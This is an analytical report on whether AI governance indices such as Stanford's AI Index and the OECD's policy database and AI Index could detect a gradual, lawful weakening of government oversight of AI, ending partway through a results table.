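# Can existing AI governance indices detect a slow, lawful decline in oversight?

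## What is a lawful decline in AI oversight, and what must an index do to detect it?

AI governance indices measure how governments and companies manage artificial intelligence. Some rank countries by a single score. Others collect statistics, such as the number of AI laws that parliaments pass each year, and a few grade the companies that build AI systems. Universities, intergovernmental bodies, nonprofits and a news outlet publish them, mostly once a year. One of the earliest, Stanford University's AI Index, dates from 2017.

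Governments respond to indices of this kind. *Regulation and its metrics* (Radaelli and Rangoni, 2025) cites a count of 3,057 sets of reforms inspired in some way by the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, which compared how easy it was to run a company in different countries. The AI indices mostly track growth in strategies, laws and readiness. Whether they could also detect public authorities gradually and lawfully losing control over AI depends on what exactly would be declining and on what a published score can measure.

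### Authority and activity

Oversight means the power of public bodies or others outside a developer to inspect, restrict, halt or penalise the development and use of AI. For example, a safety agency has oversight of a company if it has the power to test the company's new model and forbid its release.

Binding authority is the core of oversight. It requires a legal power to compel, a body able to use that power, and a penalty for refusal. A regulator has it when it can order a developer to hand over test results and fine one that refuses. Japan passed an AI Promotion Act in 2025. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act as relying on guidance, information requests and public disclosure, without penalties for the private sector. A tally of AI laws would include the Act, even though it confers no binding authority in this sense.

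Soft law covers strategies, principles, guidance and voluntary codes that nobody is legally required to follow, such as a ministry handbook advising companies to test their chatbots before release. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that soft law can be more detailed than a statute on the same subject. A company that ignores it still faces no penalty.

Much of AI governance is not legally binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, among them the European Union, Brazil, Japan and Kenya. It looked for provisions relevant to general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty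 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law. Almost every body that governments had created to evaluate AI lacked the power to act on its findings. The sample is not random, so the 22 percent figure can't be generalized to the world, but it shows that governments can address most of these areas while making few of their provisions binding.

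A rule's force also comes in degrees. Radaelli and Rangoni describe a framework from the study of international law that grades rules on three scales: obligation (how far a rule binds), precision (how little room it leaves for interpretation) and delegation (how much authority a third party has to apply it). These vary independently. For example, a statute reading "developers shall act responsibly" binds every developer but is so vague that a court could hardly find a breach.

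Policy activity is the output of policymaking, such as laws, strategies, orders and hearings, whatever its content or effect. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), the policy chapter of the AI Index, reports that the number of witnesses at AI-related hearings in the US Congress rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. The count is the same whether those witnesses argued for stricter rules or for scrapping them. Activity can even grow faster than authority. *Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities*, by Fernández-i-Marín, Knill and colleagues, starts from the observation that democratic governments produce more policies than they can effectively implement.

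An indicator is one measured item within an index, such as whether a country has an independent agency or mechanism for AI oversight. A composite index is a single score made by scaling, weighting and combining several indicators. For example, the AI and Democratic Values Index, which Puerta Pereira describes in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, scores each country on twelve such questions, with one point for "yes" and half a point for "partly", and adds up the points. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's research centre, says the main attraction of composites is that people find one number easier to read than many. It also warns that a composite may hide serious failings in some dimensions, and that problems follow when its makers ignore what is difficult to measure. The second warning applies to enforcement,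 which is difficult to measure.

### Eight legal ways to weaken oversight

A lawful decline is a weakening of oversight through valid legal steps, each of which may look minor. Imagine a country with an AI Inspection Act. Developers of large models must submit each one to a national inspectorate before release, and the inspectorate can block the release and fine anyone who evades it. The country can lose this arrangement, or most of it, in at least eight ways:

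- Repeal. Parliament abolishes the Act, and the inspectorate closes.
- Postponement. Parliament keeps the Act but moves its starting date back by two years, and two years' worth of models go out uninspected.
- Narrowing of scope. An amendment exempts models that developers sell only to businesses, and several developers rearrange their sales to qualify.
- Pre-emption by a higher level of government. Suppose that a province, and not the nation, had passed the Act. The national parliament then forbids provinces to regulate AI and passes no rules of its own.
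- Budget cuts. The inspectorate keeps every power it had, on half the money, and tests ten models a year where it used to test twenty.
- A changed mandate. A new clause instructs the inspectorate to promote the national AI industry as well as to police it, and officials begin to weigh each order against its cost to exporters.
- Non-enforcement. A new director sends letters of advice to developers who skip inspection, and stops issuing fines.
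- Rules that stand still while AI capabilities grow. The Act applies to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing. Developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less, and these fall below the line.

*Regulating AI* (2026) describes a real attempt at pre-emption in the United States. The Trump administration proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, but Congress rejected it.

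Political scientists call the last item on the list policy drift. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker 2020) defines it as a change in a policy's outcomes that occurs because nobody updates the policy when circumstances change. A minimum wage drifts if it isn't adjusted for inflation, and an agency drifts if its number of inspectors doesn't keep up with population growth. The paper distinguishes drift from conversion, in which officials use an existing rule for a new purpose, often by reinterpreting it. It also distinguishes drift from layering, in which lawmakers add a new policy on top of an old one and change how the old one works. The inspectorate's new duty to promote industry is an example of layering. An example of conversion would be its staff later deciding that "inspection" means reading a developer's own paperwork.

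Drift is probably the route that matters most for AI, because it requires no decision and the technology itself changes the circumstances. Lawmakers can guard against it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above a fixed amount of training computation (10<sup>25</sup> operations), but Schwab and colleagues note that the EU and South Korea also let authorities designate further models. Officials can then bring a model into scope without new legislation, if they choose to.

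### Why small steps are hard to see

Unlike a repeal, drift has no date, no recorded vote and no politicians who must defend it. Galvin and Hacker observe that blocking an update is less visible than revising a law, and harder to trace to any particular group. Critics also have the awkward task of arguing that an update nobody made would have led to a better result. These problems also apply to small active cuts, though less strongly. Radaelli and Rangoni write that subtle reductions are more frequent and less overt than outright termination, and that governments often disguise them as non-decisions.

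The evidence is also scattered. In the imaginary country, the postponement appears in the official gazette, the budget cut in a finance bill, and the new mandate in a clause of another statute. The director's leniency may not appear in any document. Someone who follows AI legislation closely could miss half of these changes.

The effects of these steps multiply. Suppose an amendment exempts a fifth of the models that the Act used to cover. A smaller budget then means inspectors reach a fifth fewer of the remaining models, and a cautious director pursues a fifth fewer of the violations they find. Each step leaves 80 percent of what came before, and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.512, so enforcement has fallen to about half its original level. Observers who compare each year only with the one before see no dramatic change. The number of AI laws in force is the same, or one higher if the count includes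 the amendment.

Researchers who study regulation have terms for this gap. Radaelli and Rangoni separate policy density, the number of rules and instruments in a field, from policy intensity, which covers how strict those instruments are and how widely they apply. A later refinement adds the administrative capacity to carry out the rules, because governments can dismantle a policy without changing its text. Most of the eight steps lower intensity without changing density. Counting words such as "shall" and "must" in legal texts, as some researchers have done, helps only a little. It would detect a repeal and perhaps a narrowed scope, but it would miss the budget cut, the lenient director and the drift.

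Loosening rules can be reasonable. A rule may duplicate another, cost far more than the harm it prevents, or address a danger that never appeared. Postponing a duty can be sensible when it refers to technical standards that nobody has finished writing. If governments make more rules than they can carry out, a country that drops some and properly staffs the rest might end up with more oversight. The density and intensity approach measures expansion and dismantling by the same steps, without classing either as good or bad. An AI index should do the same, because people who disagree about whether a cut was wise still need to know that it happened and how large it was.

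### Seven tests for an index

The OECD handbook treats quality as "fitness for use", so an index that is good for one purpose may be poor for another. Most AI indices exist to compare countries' progress or capacity, and their makers never claimed that they could detect decline. If an index fails one of the tests below, readers can infer less from it about a decline in oversight, but it may still serve its intended purpose.

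1. Direction: does loosening count differently from tightening? If an index counts AI laws, the Inspection Act adds one and a later act that guts it adds another. Some measures do have a direction, but the wrong one for this purpose. Radaelli and Rangoni note that several older measures of regulation lean towards how rules hinder markets, and on a scale of that sort a cut in oversight can look like an improvement.

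2. Force: does the index tell binding measures from voluntary ones? Schwab and colleagues find that inventories such as the OECD's often record which instruments a country holds and their status, without the duties they impose, on whom, or with what legal force. If the imaginary parliament swapped its Act for a voluntary code, an inventory of that type could show one instrument before and one after.

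3. Use: does it record whether authorities exercise their powers? Inspections, orders and fines are the obvious evidence. Even careful legal mapping tends to stop at the text. Schwab and colleagues code the powers that a body holds, and leave out whether it has the staff, budget or skill to exercise them. Fines alone would mislead, because a year without any could mean perfect compliance or an idle regulator, so the number of inspections has to stand beside them.

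4. Subtraction: do repealed or postponed rules leave the score? A running total of every AI law ever passed can only go up.

5. Continuity: can readers compare one edition with the next? A series break is a change of method or coverage that makes scores before and after it not comparable. If the publisher revises its indicators in the year when the inspectorate loses half its budget, a lower score could reflect either event. Slow decline makes this test more demanding than it sounds, since the comparison that matters is with five or ten years ago.

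6. Speed: how old is the evidence? The OECD handbook defines timeliness as the time between an event and the availability of data about it, judged by whether people can still act on the information. With a two-year lag and one weakening step a year, the first step becomes visible as the third takes effect.

7. Scope: does the index cover rules for the most capable AI systems? In the sample that Schwab and colleagues mapped, three quarters of the binding instruments never define general-purpose AI, and the duties that do apply tend to fall on those who deploy or buy a system and seldom on its developer. A country could gain points for rules on welfare algorithms while it lost its grip on the most powerful models. Drift makes this test necessary even for an index that passes the other six, because a drifting rule stays in force, binding and regularly applied, to systems that matter less each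 year.

### The indices and their publishers

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI publishes the AI Index, whose stated mission is to provide "comprehensive, unbiased data" on AI. The OECD keeps the AI Policy Navigator, a database of national policies, and publishes the OECD.AI Index, which monitors how countries implement the OECD's Recommendation on AI (Adeleke, Adams et al., *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*). The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, produces the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) to track how far countries move from high-level commitments to concrete action. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy and research group, runs the AI and Democratic Values Index, which compares national policies with democratic values. Adeleke and colleagues also list three indices of readiness or capacity: the consultancy Oxford Insights rates how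 prepared governments are to use AI in the public sector, the International Monetary Fund rates how prepared countries are to adopt it, and the news outlet Tortoise Media ranks national AI capacity. Other scorecards grade AI developers instead of states. The best known is the AI Safety Index, in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute assesses how leading AI companies manage the dangers of their own systems.

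## What does the Stanford AI Index count as AI policy?

The policy chapter of Stanford's AI Index presents several data series, each with its own source and inclusion criteria. The Index does not give countries an overall grade for AI governance. Five of the series in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) are relevant to oversight, some only distantly.

| Series | Source | What counts as one | Result |
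|---|---|---|---|
| Laws in G20 countries | Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks digital regulation | An enacted national law about AI | US 25, South Korea 17 (2016–25) |
| US state laws | Websites of all 50 legislatures | An enacted law whose final text contains "artificial intelligence" | 150 in 2025 |
| US federal regulations | The Federal Register, the government's official journal | A rule or executive order that a search for "artificial intelligence" finds | 58 in 2025 |
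| Witnesses in Congress | Congress.gov | One person's appearance at a hearing mainly about AI | 102 in 2025 |
| National strategies | Oxford Insights, with Stanford's updates | A country that has published an AI strategy | Over half of new strategies in 2024 came from emerging economies |

The chapter also covers what governments build and buy, such as supercomputers and AI contracts, and counts rules that keep data inside national borders.

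### One law, one unit

The G20 count is largely automated. According to Stanford HAI's appendix to the report, an AI browser agent searches official websites in the local language for terms such as "machine learning" and "algorithm". Google's language model Gemini then classifies each text as AI legislation or not. In a second pass, it records the sectors the law affects, its objectives and the agency responsible for it. Stanford's staff check the final list by hand. Almost none of this detail appears in the published charts, which count each law as one unit.

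The laws the index counts vary widely. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a report. Japan's AI Promotion Act requires the government to write an AI Basic Plan and sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, but has no penalties for companies. Each law adds one to its country's total, though neither allows an authority to inspect an advanced model or stop its release.

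Some of the items the Index counts have even less to do with oversight. The previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), used a simple keyword search and described a sample of the results. It counted a French law because the law lets the audiovisual regulator use AI to detect copyright infringement, and a Belgian decree because it created a committee to advise the government.

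The count also misses some binding rules. The EU belongs to the G20, but the chart of countries has no bar for it. So the EU's AI Act isn't counted, although Italy's 2025 law, which fills in national details around that Act, is. China's total for the whole decade is also one, even though its regulators finalised rules requiring labels on AI-generated content in March 2025. The labelling rules were probably left out because the series covers laws but not rules that regulators issue.

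### Why the running total cannot fall

The figure of 25 for the United States is the number of AI laws it passed from 2016 to 2025. Because the count is cumulative, a country's total can't fall, even if the country stops enforcing all its AI laws.

Repeal is a partial exception. The 2025 edition excluded laws that had since been repealed, though the 2026 appendix contains no rule on repeal. Even under the 2025 rule, a repealed law would disappear from the count for the year it was passed, and the chart would not drop at the date of repeal, so readers could notice the change only by comparing two editions.

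The G20 countries passed 11 AI laws in 2025. If next year's number is lower, that will mean only that parliaments passed fewer new laws, as one would expect after a country adopts a comprehensive one.

Omnibus laws bundle many measures together. The annual US defence authorisation act, for example, often absorbs smaller bills that members first proposed separately. Stanford counts such a law once, however many AI provisions it has, which Stanford HAI points out may understate the amount of policymaking. Counting this way also hides the direction of policy, because a single statute could strip an agency of its powers over AI and also fund AI research, and it would still count as one law.

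### A break between editions

The 2025 edition covered 114 countries and reported 204 AI laws for 2016–24. The 2026 edition covers only the G20 and uses the new automated method. Its numbers differ a lot from those of the year before, and a footnote includes a warning that they may.

| Country | Laws 2016–24 (2025 edition) | Laws 2016–25 (2026 edition) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
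| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| Italy | 10 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| France | 9 | 10 |
| China | 4 | 1 |
| Germany | 4 | 5 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |

The second column covers an extra year, so a country's figure could be lower there only if laws were repealed or the method changed, yet five of the nine are lower. New laws can't explain all the increases either. The other four countries gained 12 laws between them, but the entire G20 passed only 11 in 2025, including at least two from the United States and Italy. Anyone who compared the editions would conclude that the United States had lost two AI laws during a year of federal deregulation. The index would seem to have detected a decline, when the drop came from the change of method.

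This was the second break in two years. For the 2025 edition, Stanford had already shrunk its sample of countries because it had trouble accessing some legislative databases. The 2026 chapter also drops two older series. One tracked mentions of AI in the proceedings of 75 legislatures, which rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024. The other compared the number of AI bills proposed in the US Congress with the number that passed. In 2024, members proposed 221 and 4 passed.

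### State laws and federal regulations

The state series is more stable. The state figures in each edition's map add up to 265 laws for 2016–24 and 416 for 2016–25. The difference of 151 almost matches the 150 laws Stanford reports for 2025. The inclusion rule is slightly looser than the chapter suggests. A footnote in the chapter limits the count to laws containing the phrase "artificial intelligence", but according to the appendix, Stanford also adds laws without the phrase if they appear on a tracker run by the firm MultiState.

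The number of state AI laws grew from fewer than 10 in 2020 to 131 in 2024 and 150 in 2025, but these counts don't show what the laws do. California's 20 laws from 2025 include SB 53, which makes developers of large models disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed the same year, lets government limit the lawful use of computing only where the limits are "demonstrably necessary" and narrowly drawn, though it also requires risk management policies for AI that controls critical infrastructure. Texas passed a Responsible AI Governance Act after lawmakers had removed most of the private-sector duties in the original proposal, and a count of enacted laws doesn't reflect such removals.

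"Regulation" has a broad meaning in the federal series. The total was 25 in 2023, 59 in 2024 and 58 in 2025. The Executive Office of the President issued 28 of the 58. The 2025 items include a Justice Department rule that prohibits or restricts certain transfers of Americans' sensitive data to "countries of concern", and an executive order on AI education that creates a task force and a competition for students and teachers. They also include an executive order that directs agencies to withdraw earlier AI measures.

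### Who testifies in Congress

Unlike the others, the witness series concerns whom lawmakers listen to. Stanford's researchers searched for hearings by keyword, checked by hand that AI was the central subject, and recorded each witness's affiliation. They found 425 appearances at 107 hearings. (The appendix gives the end date as January 30, 2025, probably a mistake for 2026, since the chart shows 102 witnesses for 2025.) The annual number of witnesses jumped from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, after ChatGPT and similar tools had reached the public.

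The mix of witnesses changed too. Between the Congress of 2017–18 and the one that began in 2025, industry's share rose from 13 to 37 percent, while government's fell from 35 to 10 percent and academia's fell from 26 to 15 percent. The share classed as "other", which includes civil society and nonprofit organisations, rose from 26 to 38 percent. The chapter calls industry the largest group, though "other" is one percentage point larger.

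These shares might indicate who influences lawmakers. If lawmakers hear often from the companies they might regulate, and seldom from the officials who would do the regulating, they may come to see the problem as the companies do. Of the five series, only this one might plausibly show a weakening of oversight before any law changes.

But the evidence is weak. The percentages for 2017–18 are consistent with as few as 23 witnesses, 3 from industry and 8 from government. In 2025, government officials made up 10% of 102 witnesses, or about 10 people, so the number of officials testifying may not have fallen. Congress may have invited many more outsiders instead. Stanford also doesn't record what the witnesses asked for, and we can't tell that from their affiliations alone.

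### What happens to the caveats

Stanford HAI acknowledges most of these limits. It warns that volume is "not a measure of significance" and that one major law can have more impact and enforcement weight than dozens of narrow ones. It also says that its data on national strategies record what governments have published, regardless of whether or how well they carried it out. The data are therefore evidence of intent rather than progress, and the map shows a country that shelved its strategy the same way as one that followed it.

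Others who use the numbers don't always repeat the caveats. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) includes the two main ones, that each law counts once and that the number of laws does not capture their importance, but its notes don't mention the change of method. The law firm Burges Salmon repeats the figures 25, 17 and 150, then adds that federal policy moved towards deregulation. That addition arguably helps readers more than a general warning about volume would.

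The AI Index tells its readers not to treat the volume of policy as a measure of its significance, but Stanford's own publicity has been less careful. Stanford HAI announced the 2025 edition with a headline about "Record Growth in AI Capabilities, Investment, and Regulation". The American numbers support that, since state laws and federal regulations had both more than doubled in a year. The worldwide count supports it less well, because the 40 laws passed in 2024 were fewer than in 2022. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, a methods paper by Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), treats volume as significance when it cites the 23 federal AI laws passed since 2017 as evidence that the United States "took a proactive stance in AI regulation".

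### From law counts to a country ranking

That paper describes the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, the only place where Stanford turns policy data into a composite score. The tool ranks 36 countries on 42 indicators, grouped into eight "pillars" such as research, economy and infrastructure. Vibrancy means the level of activity, development and impact of AI in a country. Puerta Pereira therefore classes the ranking as an index of AI development and adoption, not governance.

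The policy pillar has three indicators: whether a country has a national AI strategy, how many AI laws it passed, and how often its legislature mentioned AI. For each one, the tool converts a country's raw value *x* to a scale from 0 to 100, using the lowest and highest values among all countries:

score = 100 × (*x* − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

In the 2024 version, laws make up 38.46 percent of the policy pillar, and the pillar makes up 11.43 percent of the overall index, so laws account for about 4.4 percent of the index. Fattorini and colleagues kept the pillar's weight low partly because they lacked other measures, such as government budgets for AI.

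Suppose the busiest parliament passes eight AI laws in a year and the least busy passes none. A country that passes two scores 25 on this indicator, which adds about 1.1 points to its overall score. The ranking uses one calendar year of data at a time, so if those two laws set up a powerful regulator and parliament passes nothing the following year, the country loses the 1.1 points. If in the third year it passes one law abolishing the regulator, and the busiest parliament still passes eight, it regains about half of them. Unlike the running total, the indicator can fall, but it falls when lawmaking pauses and rises when lawmaking resumes, whether the new laws strengthen or weaken oversight.

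The other two indicators are no better at detecting a loss of oversight. A country gets full marks just for having a strategy. Where data are missing, the tool fills in that year's median for all countries, so a country whose legislature stopped publishing its proceedings would still get the median score for mentions of AI.

The tool also has a separate sub-index for policy, governance and public engagement, which Fattorini and colleagues say evaluates the "level of activity". The United States scored highest in 2023 with 63.14 points, followed by the United Kingdom with 60.21. Three of the sub-index's six indicators come from social media. One of these rises as posts about AI become more positive, so a country's score would fall if its public grew worried about AI.

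None of this is a flaw in a measure of vibrancy, but it becomes a problem when readers take the policy component as a measure of control. Press coverage only mildly encourages that reading. Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024) lists AI legislation alongside private investment among indicators of the strength of a country's AI ecosystem. The exact weights may have changed since then. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2025) announced a "streamlined indicator set" in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, though AI Spectrum India still lists policy and governance among the tool's dimensions.

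### Results on the seven tests

In the chapter's commentary, the Stanford AI Index states that US federal policy shifted towards deregulation in 2025 and describes how Texas scaled back its bill. The downloadable data don't show this loosening of oversight, and other publishers reuse the data rather than the commentary. The results below are for the data.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
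| Direction | Fail | A law that loosens oversight adds as much as one that tightens it. |
| Force | Partial | Laws and strategies have separate series, but laws with and without penalties share one. |
| Use | Fail | No series covers inspections, orders, fines or regulators' budgets. |
| Subtraction | Fail | Postponed and narrowed laws stay in the totals, and the 2026 edition has no stated rule for repealed ones. |
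| Continuity | Partial | The state series runs on from one edition to the next. The international one does not. |
| Speed | Mostly pass | The 2026 edition came out in April, between about 4 and 16 months after the events of 2025. |
| Scope | Fail | Rules for the most capable models have no series of their own, and the EU's AI Act is missing from the country totals. |

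## What do the OECD's policy database and its AI Index record?

Stanford's researchers find and classify AI laws themselves, whereas the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 mostly wealthy member countries, relies partly on governments to describe their own policies. Two of its products are easy to confuse because both cover national AI policy and share the website OECD.AI. The AI Policy Navigator is a database with an entry for each policy and no scores. The OECD.AI Index scores each member country on how far it has implemented the OECD's Recommendation on AI. Governments adopted the Recommendation in 2019 and updated it in 2024, and five of its ten principles are recommendations to policymakers.

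### How a policy enters the Navigator

The Navigator replaced an earlier OECD policy database. The OECD counted over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations when it introduced the Navigator.

The OECD's policy database defines "initiative" broadly. Its American list, *AI initiatives from United States*, includes the national AI Action Plan, a 2019 executive order, a memorandum on how federal agencies should buy AI, and a North Carolina programme that connects state agencies with AI vendors. It also includes Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to build data centres. Counting the American entries would therefore give a private building project the same weight as an executive order.

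Official contact points in governments and international organisations maintain the entries, along with the OECD's own experts. Users can see who submitted or updated each entry, and when (OECD, 2025).

One example is Executive Order 14179, in which President Trump told federal agencies in January 2025 to take a "pro-innovation" approach to AI. A national contact point added it to the Navigator on 3 June 2026, and an OECD analyst updated the entry the next day. The entry, OECD's *Executive Order 14179* (2026), categorises the order as "Regulations, guidelines and standards". It lists the type as "Amendment to/repeal of existing legislation", the status as active, the start year as 2025 and the legal force as binding. The Navigator also has fields for the responsible organisation, end year, target sectors and related OECD principles.

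The field for legal force is an improvement on Stanford's count, which has no such field. But the field has only two values, binding and non-binding, so it doesn't distinguish policies that add oversight from those that reduce it. Order 14179, for example, requires federal agencies to identify rules that may inhibit AI innovation and begin repealing or modifying them. If a researcher counted binding American policies as a measure of oversight, this order to reduce oversight would raise the total by one.

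The Navigator's initiative type helps a little because it includes a label for repeals, which Stanford's data lack. However, the label also covers amendments, so a law that doubles a regulator's powers could have the same type as a law that abolishes the regulator. Users have to read the description to learn what the law does.

### What happens to an entry after a repeal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, was the main federal order on AI safety before Trump returned to office. Digital Policy Alert's *Safety measures in executive order on the safe secure and trustworthy development* classifies the order's safety measures under design and testing standards for AI development. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

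In late November 2026, the Navigator still had an entry for the revoked order, OECD's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, so revoking a policy doesn't remove it from the database. Editors can record a policy's end in the status and end-year fields. Below the entry, the page shows summaries of other American initiatives, and the one for Order 14179 mentions the revocation.

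Expired programmes can also remain listed. *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, a study of the earlier database as of August 2022, found that it still included an Australian scholarship scheme that had ended in 2021.

Keeping old policies makes sense in a repository, because researchers need to know what used to exist. But it gives the total number of entries the same weakness as Stanford's running total, and users must filter by status to avoid it. The list of American initiatives doesn't help them do this, because it shows each policy's start year but not its status or end year.

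An end year also doesn't show whether a policy expired on schedule, was replaced by a stronger law or was revoked by a new government. Digital Policy Alert's page on Order 14110, by contrast, lists the status "revoked" and the exact dates of adoption and revocation. Navigator entries show the date of the latest update but not what the editor changed. If an official moved a law's start year from 2026 to 2028, later visitors would see 2028 and no sign of a postponement.

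The two trackers also differ on which order was responsible for the revocation. The OECD credits Order 14179, which it dates 20 January 2025. Digital Policy Alert links to a different order of that date, on "initial rescissions", which cancelled a series of the previous administration's actions. The Navigator's editors seem to have merged the two orders. The mistake is small, but it would mislead anyone who used the Navigator to date the steps of a decline.

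Entries can also be out of date. The OECD's entry for its own AI Index (OECD, 2025) was last updated in July 2025. In May 2026, three months after the Index came out, the entry still gave its status as "Proposed or under development". An analyst updated the entry for the Navigator itself, OECD's *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025), on 25 December 2025, but the overview still consisted of the words "To be determined". Two entries out of more than 1,300 can't establish an error rate. But if the OECD is slow to update the status of its own projects, a repeal in a member country could easily go unrecorded for a while. Order 14179 took over 16 months to get an entry.

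Of the eight ways to weaken oversight, the Navigator can record a repeal. It can also record a postponement, a narrowing or a pre-emption if someone enters the law that causes it. It has no obvious place for budget cuts, non-enforcement or drift. Its fields describe a policy but don't cover how many inspectors apply it.

### When governments report on themselves

A government that lists a new AI strategy looks active to investors and other governments, but it gains nothing by listing a cut to its AI regulator. A database that depends on official contacts is therefore likely to contain too many launches and too few cutbacks.

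The study of the earlier database offers some support for the first half of that claim. Governments had relabelled old programmes as AI policy. Italy listed a supercomputing centre with a start date of 1969, and Belgium listed a microelectronics centre from 1984. Portugal listed a programme to simplify administrative procedures that had no apparent connection to AI. Argentina, Germany and Australia had duplicate entries. Strategies were the largest group of initiatives. Only 41 initiatives, or 5 percent, had a word such as "trust", "responsible" or "ethical" in the title, although the OECD assigned 170 to its theme of values for trustworthy AI.

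All of these errors inflate the count, but governments also left out activities that would have made them look good. Only Argentina and Egypt listed their participation in UNESCO's work on an agreement about AI ethics. This suggests that the errors come from carelessness as much as from a wish to look good. The study is four years old, and the OECD has since redesigned the database it describes.

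A good argument for relying on official contacts is that they know their own legal systems best. A French official, for example, would probably have left out the copyright law that Stanford once counted. The OECD's analysts also edit what governments submit, and the labels on each entry show that they did.

The entry for Order 14179 is encouraging because it openly describes the order as a "fundamental reorientation" away from the previous administration's focus on safeguards. But the Trump administration had no reason to hide this change, because it presented deregulation as an achievement. It titled the order "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence."

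Self-reporting therefore works better for loosening that governments advertise than for changes they would rather not discuss, such as a smaller inspection budget or a director who stops issuing fines. A slow decline may consist mostly of such changes. The labels on entries don't help when nobody has written an entry. OECD analysts could add the missing entries, but they would first have to find out about the changes, and an organisation that belongs to its member governments may hesitate to publish what a member would prefer to leave out. The OECD also plans a simpler interface that lets contact points submit initiatives directly, which should make the Navigator faster but also more dependent on what governments choose to report.

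### What the OECD.AI Index scores

The OECD (2026) published the technical paper for its Index on 19 February 2026. The OECD groups the Index's 28 indicators into sub-components and then into five components, one for each recommendation to governments. To calculate the Index, the OECD (2026) harmonises data from different sources, estimates missing values (imputation), converts the indicators to a common scale, weights them and combines them.

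Tran's review of research on national control over AI, *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), reproduces the component scores for 2024 and calculates the median for all 38 countries. The table gives the OECD's recommendations, slightly shortened.

| Component | Recommendation to governments | United States | France | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Invest in AI research and development | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.345 |
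| Infrastructure | Foster an inclusive ecosystem that enables AI | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Policy environment | Shape an enabling, interoperable governance and policy environment | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Jobs and skills | Build human capacity and prepare for changes in the labour market | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| International co-operation | Co-operate internationally for trustworthy AI | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

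Only the policy environment component is mainly about governance. The other four cover research, infrastructure, skills and international co-operation. A country can therefore improve its overall score by training more AI specialists while its regulators lose power. The size of this effect depends on how the components are weighted. With equal weights, the United States would score 0.66 and France 0.54. If the US policy environment score then fell to the median, the overall US score would be 0.57, still above France's.

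The policy component may not measure binding authority well either. The United States scored well above France for 2024, even though the EU's AI Act, which provides for fines, had entered into force in France that August and the United States had no comparable statute. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because most of the Act's duties had not begun to apply and Order 14110 was still in force. But a measure of binding authority would probably not have put the United States so far ahead. The recommendation behind the component calls for an "enabling" environment, and a government could argue that removing a rule that slows developers down makes its environment more enabling.

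Tran also looked at the scores, in a review of whether institutions can change course when a technology turns out badly. Changing course requires evidence of the problem to reach someone with the authority to act on it. In Tran's view, the policy component documents some formal arrangements and policy conditions, but a higher policy score can't establish that a route for correcting mistakes works. That would also require knowing who has the authority to decide, whether anyone can review the response, and whether action followed.

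The OECD doesn't claim that its Index can detect a slow, lawful decline in oversight. Its page *AI Index* says that the Index is neither a ranking nor an absolute measure of how far countries have implemented the Recommendation, and that it does not prescribe particular policies. The Recommendation is soft law, and none of the five headings mentions a power to inspect, halt or penalise. A country could presumably go a long way towards implementing the Recommendation without giving any public body such a power.

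### Who shaped the Index, and how current it is

The OECD wanted a "government-endorsed methodology" for its *AI Index*, according to an earlier outline of the project. It developed the Index with an expert group that met eight times over two years and included people from Stanford, Oxford's business school and the European Commission's research centre. It also presented the methods and results five times to its working party on AI governance, where member countries have delegates. This process gives the scores legitimacy with the officials meant to use them. It also let the governments being assessed comment on the assessment, which may have made it harder to include indicators that would embarrass them, such as how rarely a regulator uses its powers.

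The OECD had hoped that the Index would inform its 2024 review of the AI principles, but the technical paper came out almost two years after the principles were updated in May 2024. According to NRAT's *ОЕСР* (2026), a summary by Ukraine's national repository of academic texts, the paper gives results for 2023 and 2024 and checks how robust and sensitive they are. Such checks test whether scores depend heavily on choices like the weights, not whether the indicators cover enforcement.

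The Index has two years of results, enough for a short series. That series could be hard to continue, because the OECD designed the Index to allow new indicators, and each addition could create a series break. The OECD warns that indicators and data may change from year to year, and it advises readers to interpret changes in the scores with care.

The Index also lags far behind events. The OECD intends to update it every year, but in early December 2026 the data still dated from 19 February. The latest component scores that Tran found were for 2024. Anyone using them to judge American AI policy would see a score of 0.87 for a period that ended before Trump revoked Order 14110.

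### Results on the seven tests

| Test | AI Policy Navigator | OECD.AI Index |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Partial. It has a label for repeals, but the same label covers amendments that tighten rules. | Doubtful. The policy component is about an "enabling" environment, so a cut in oversight need not lower it. |
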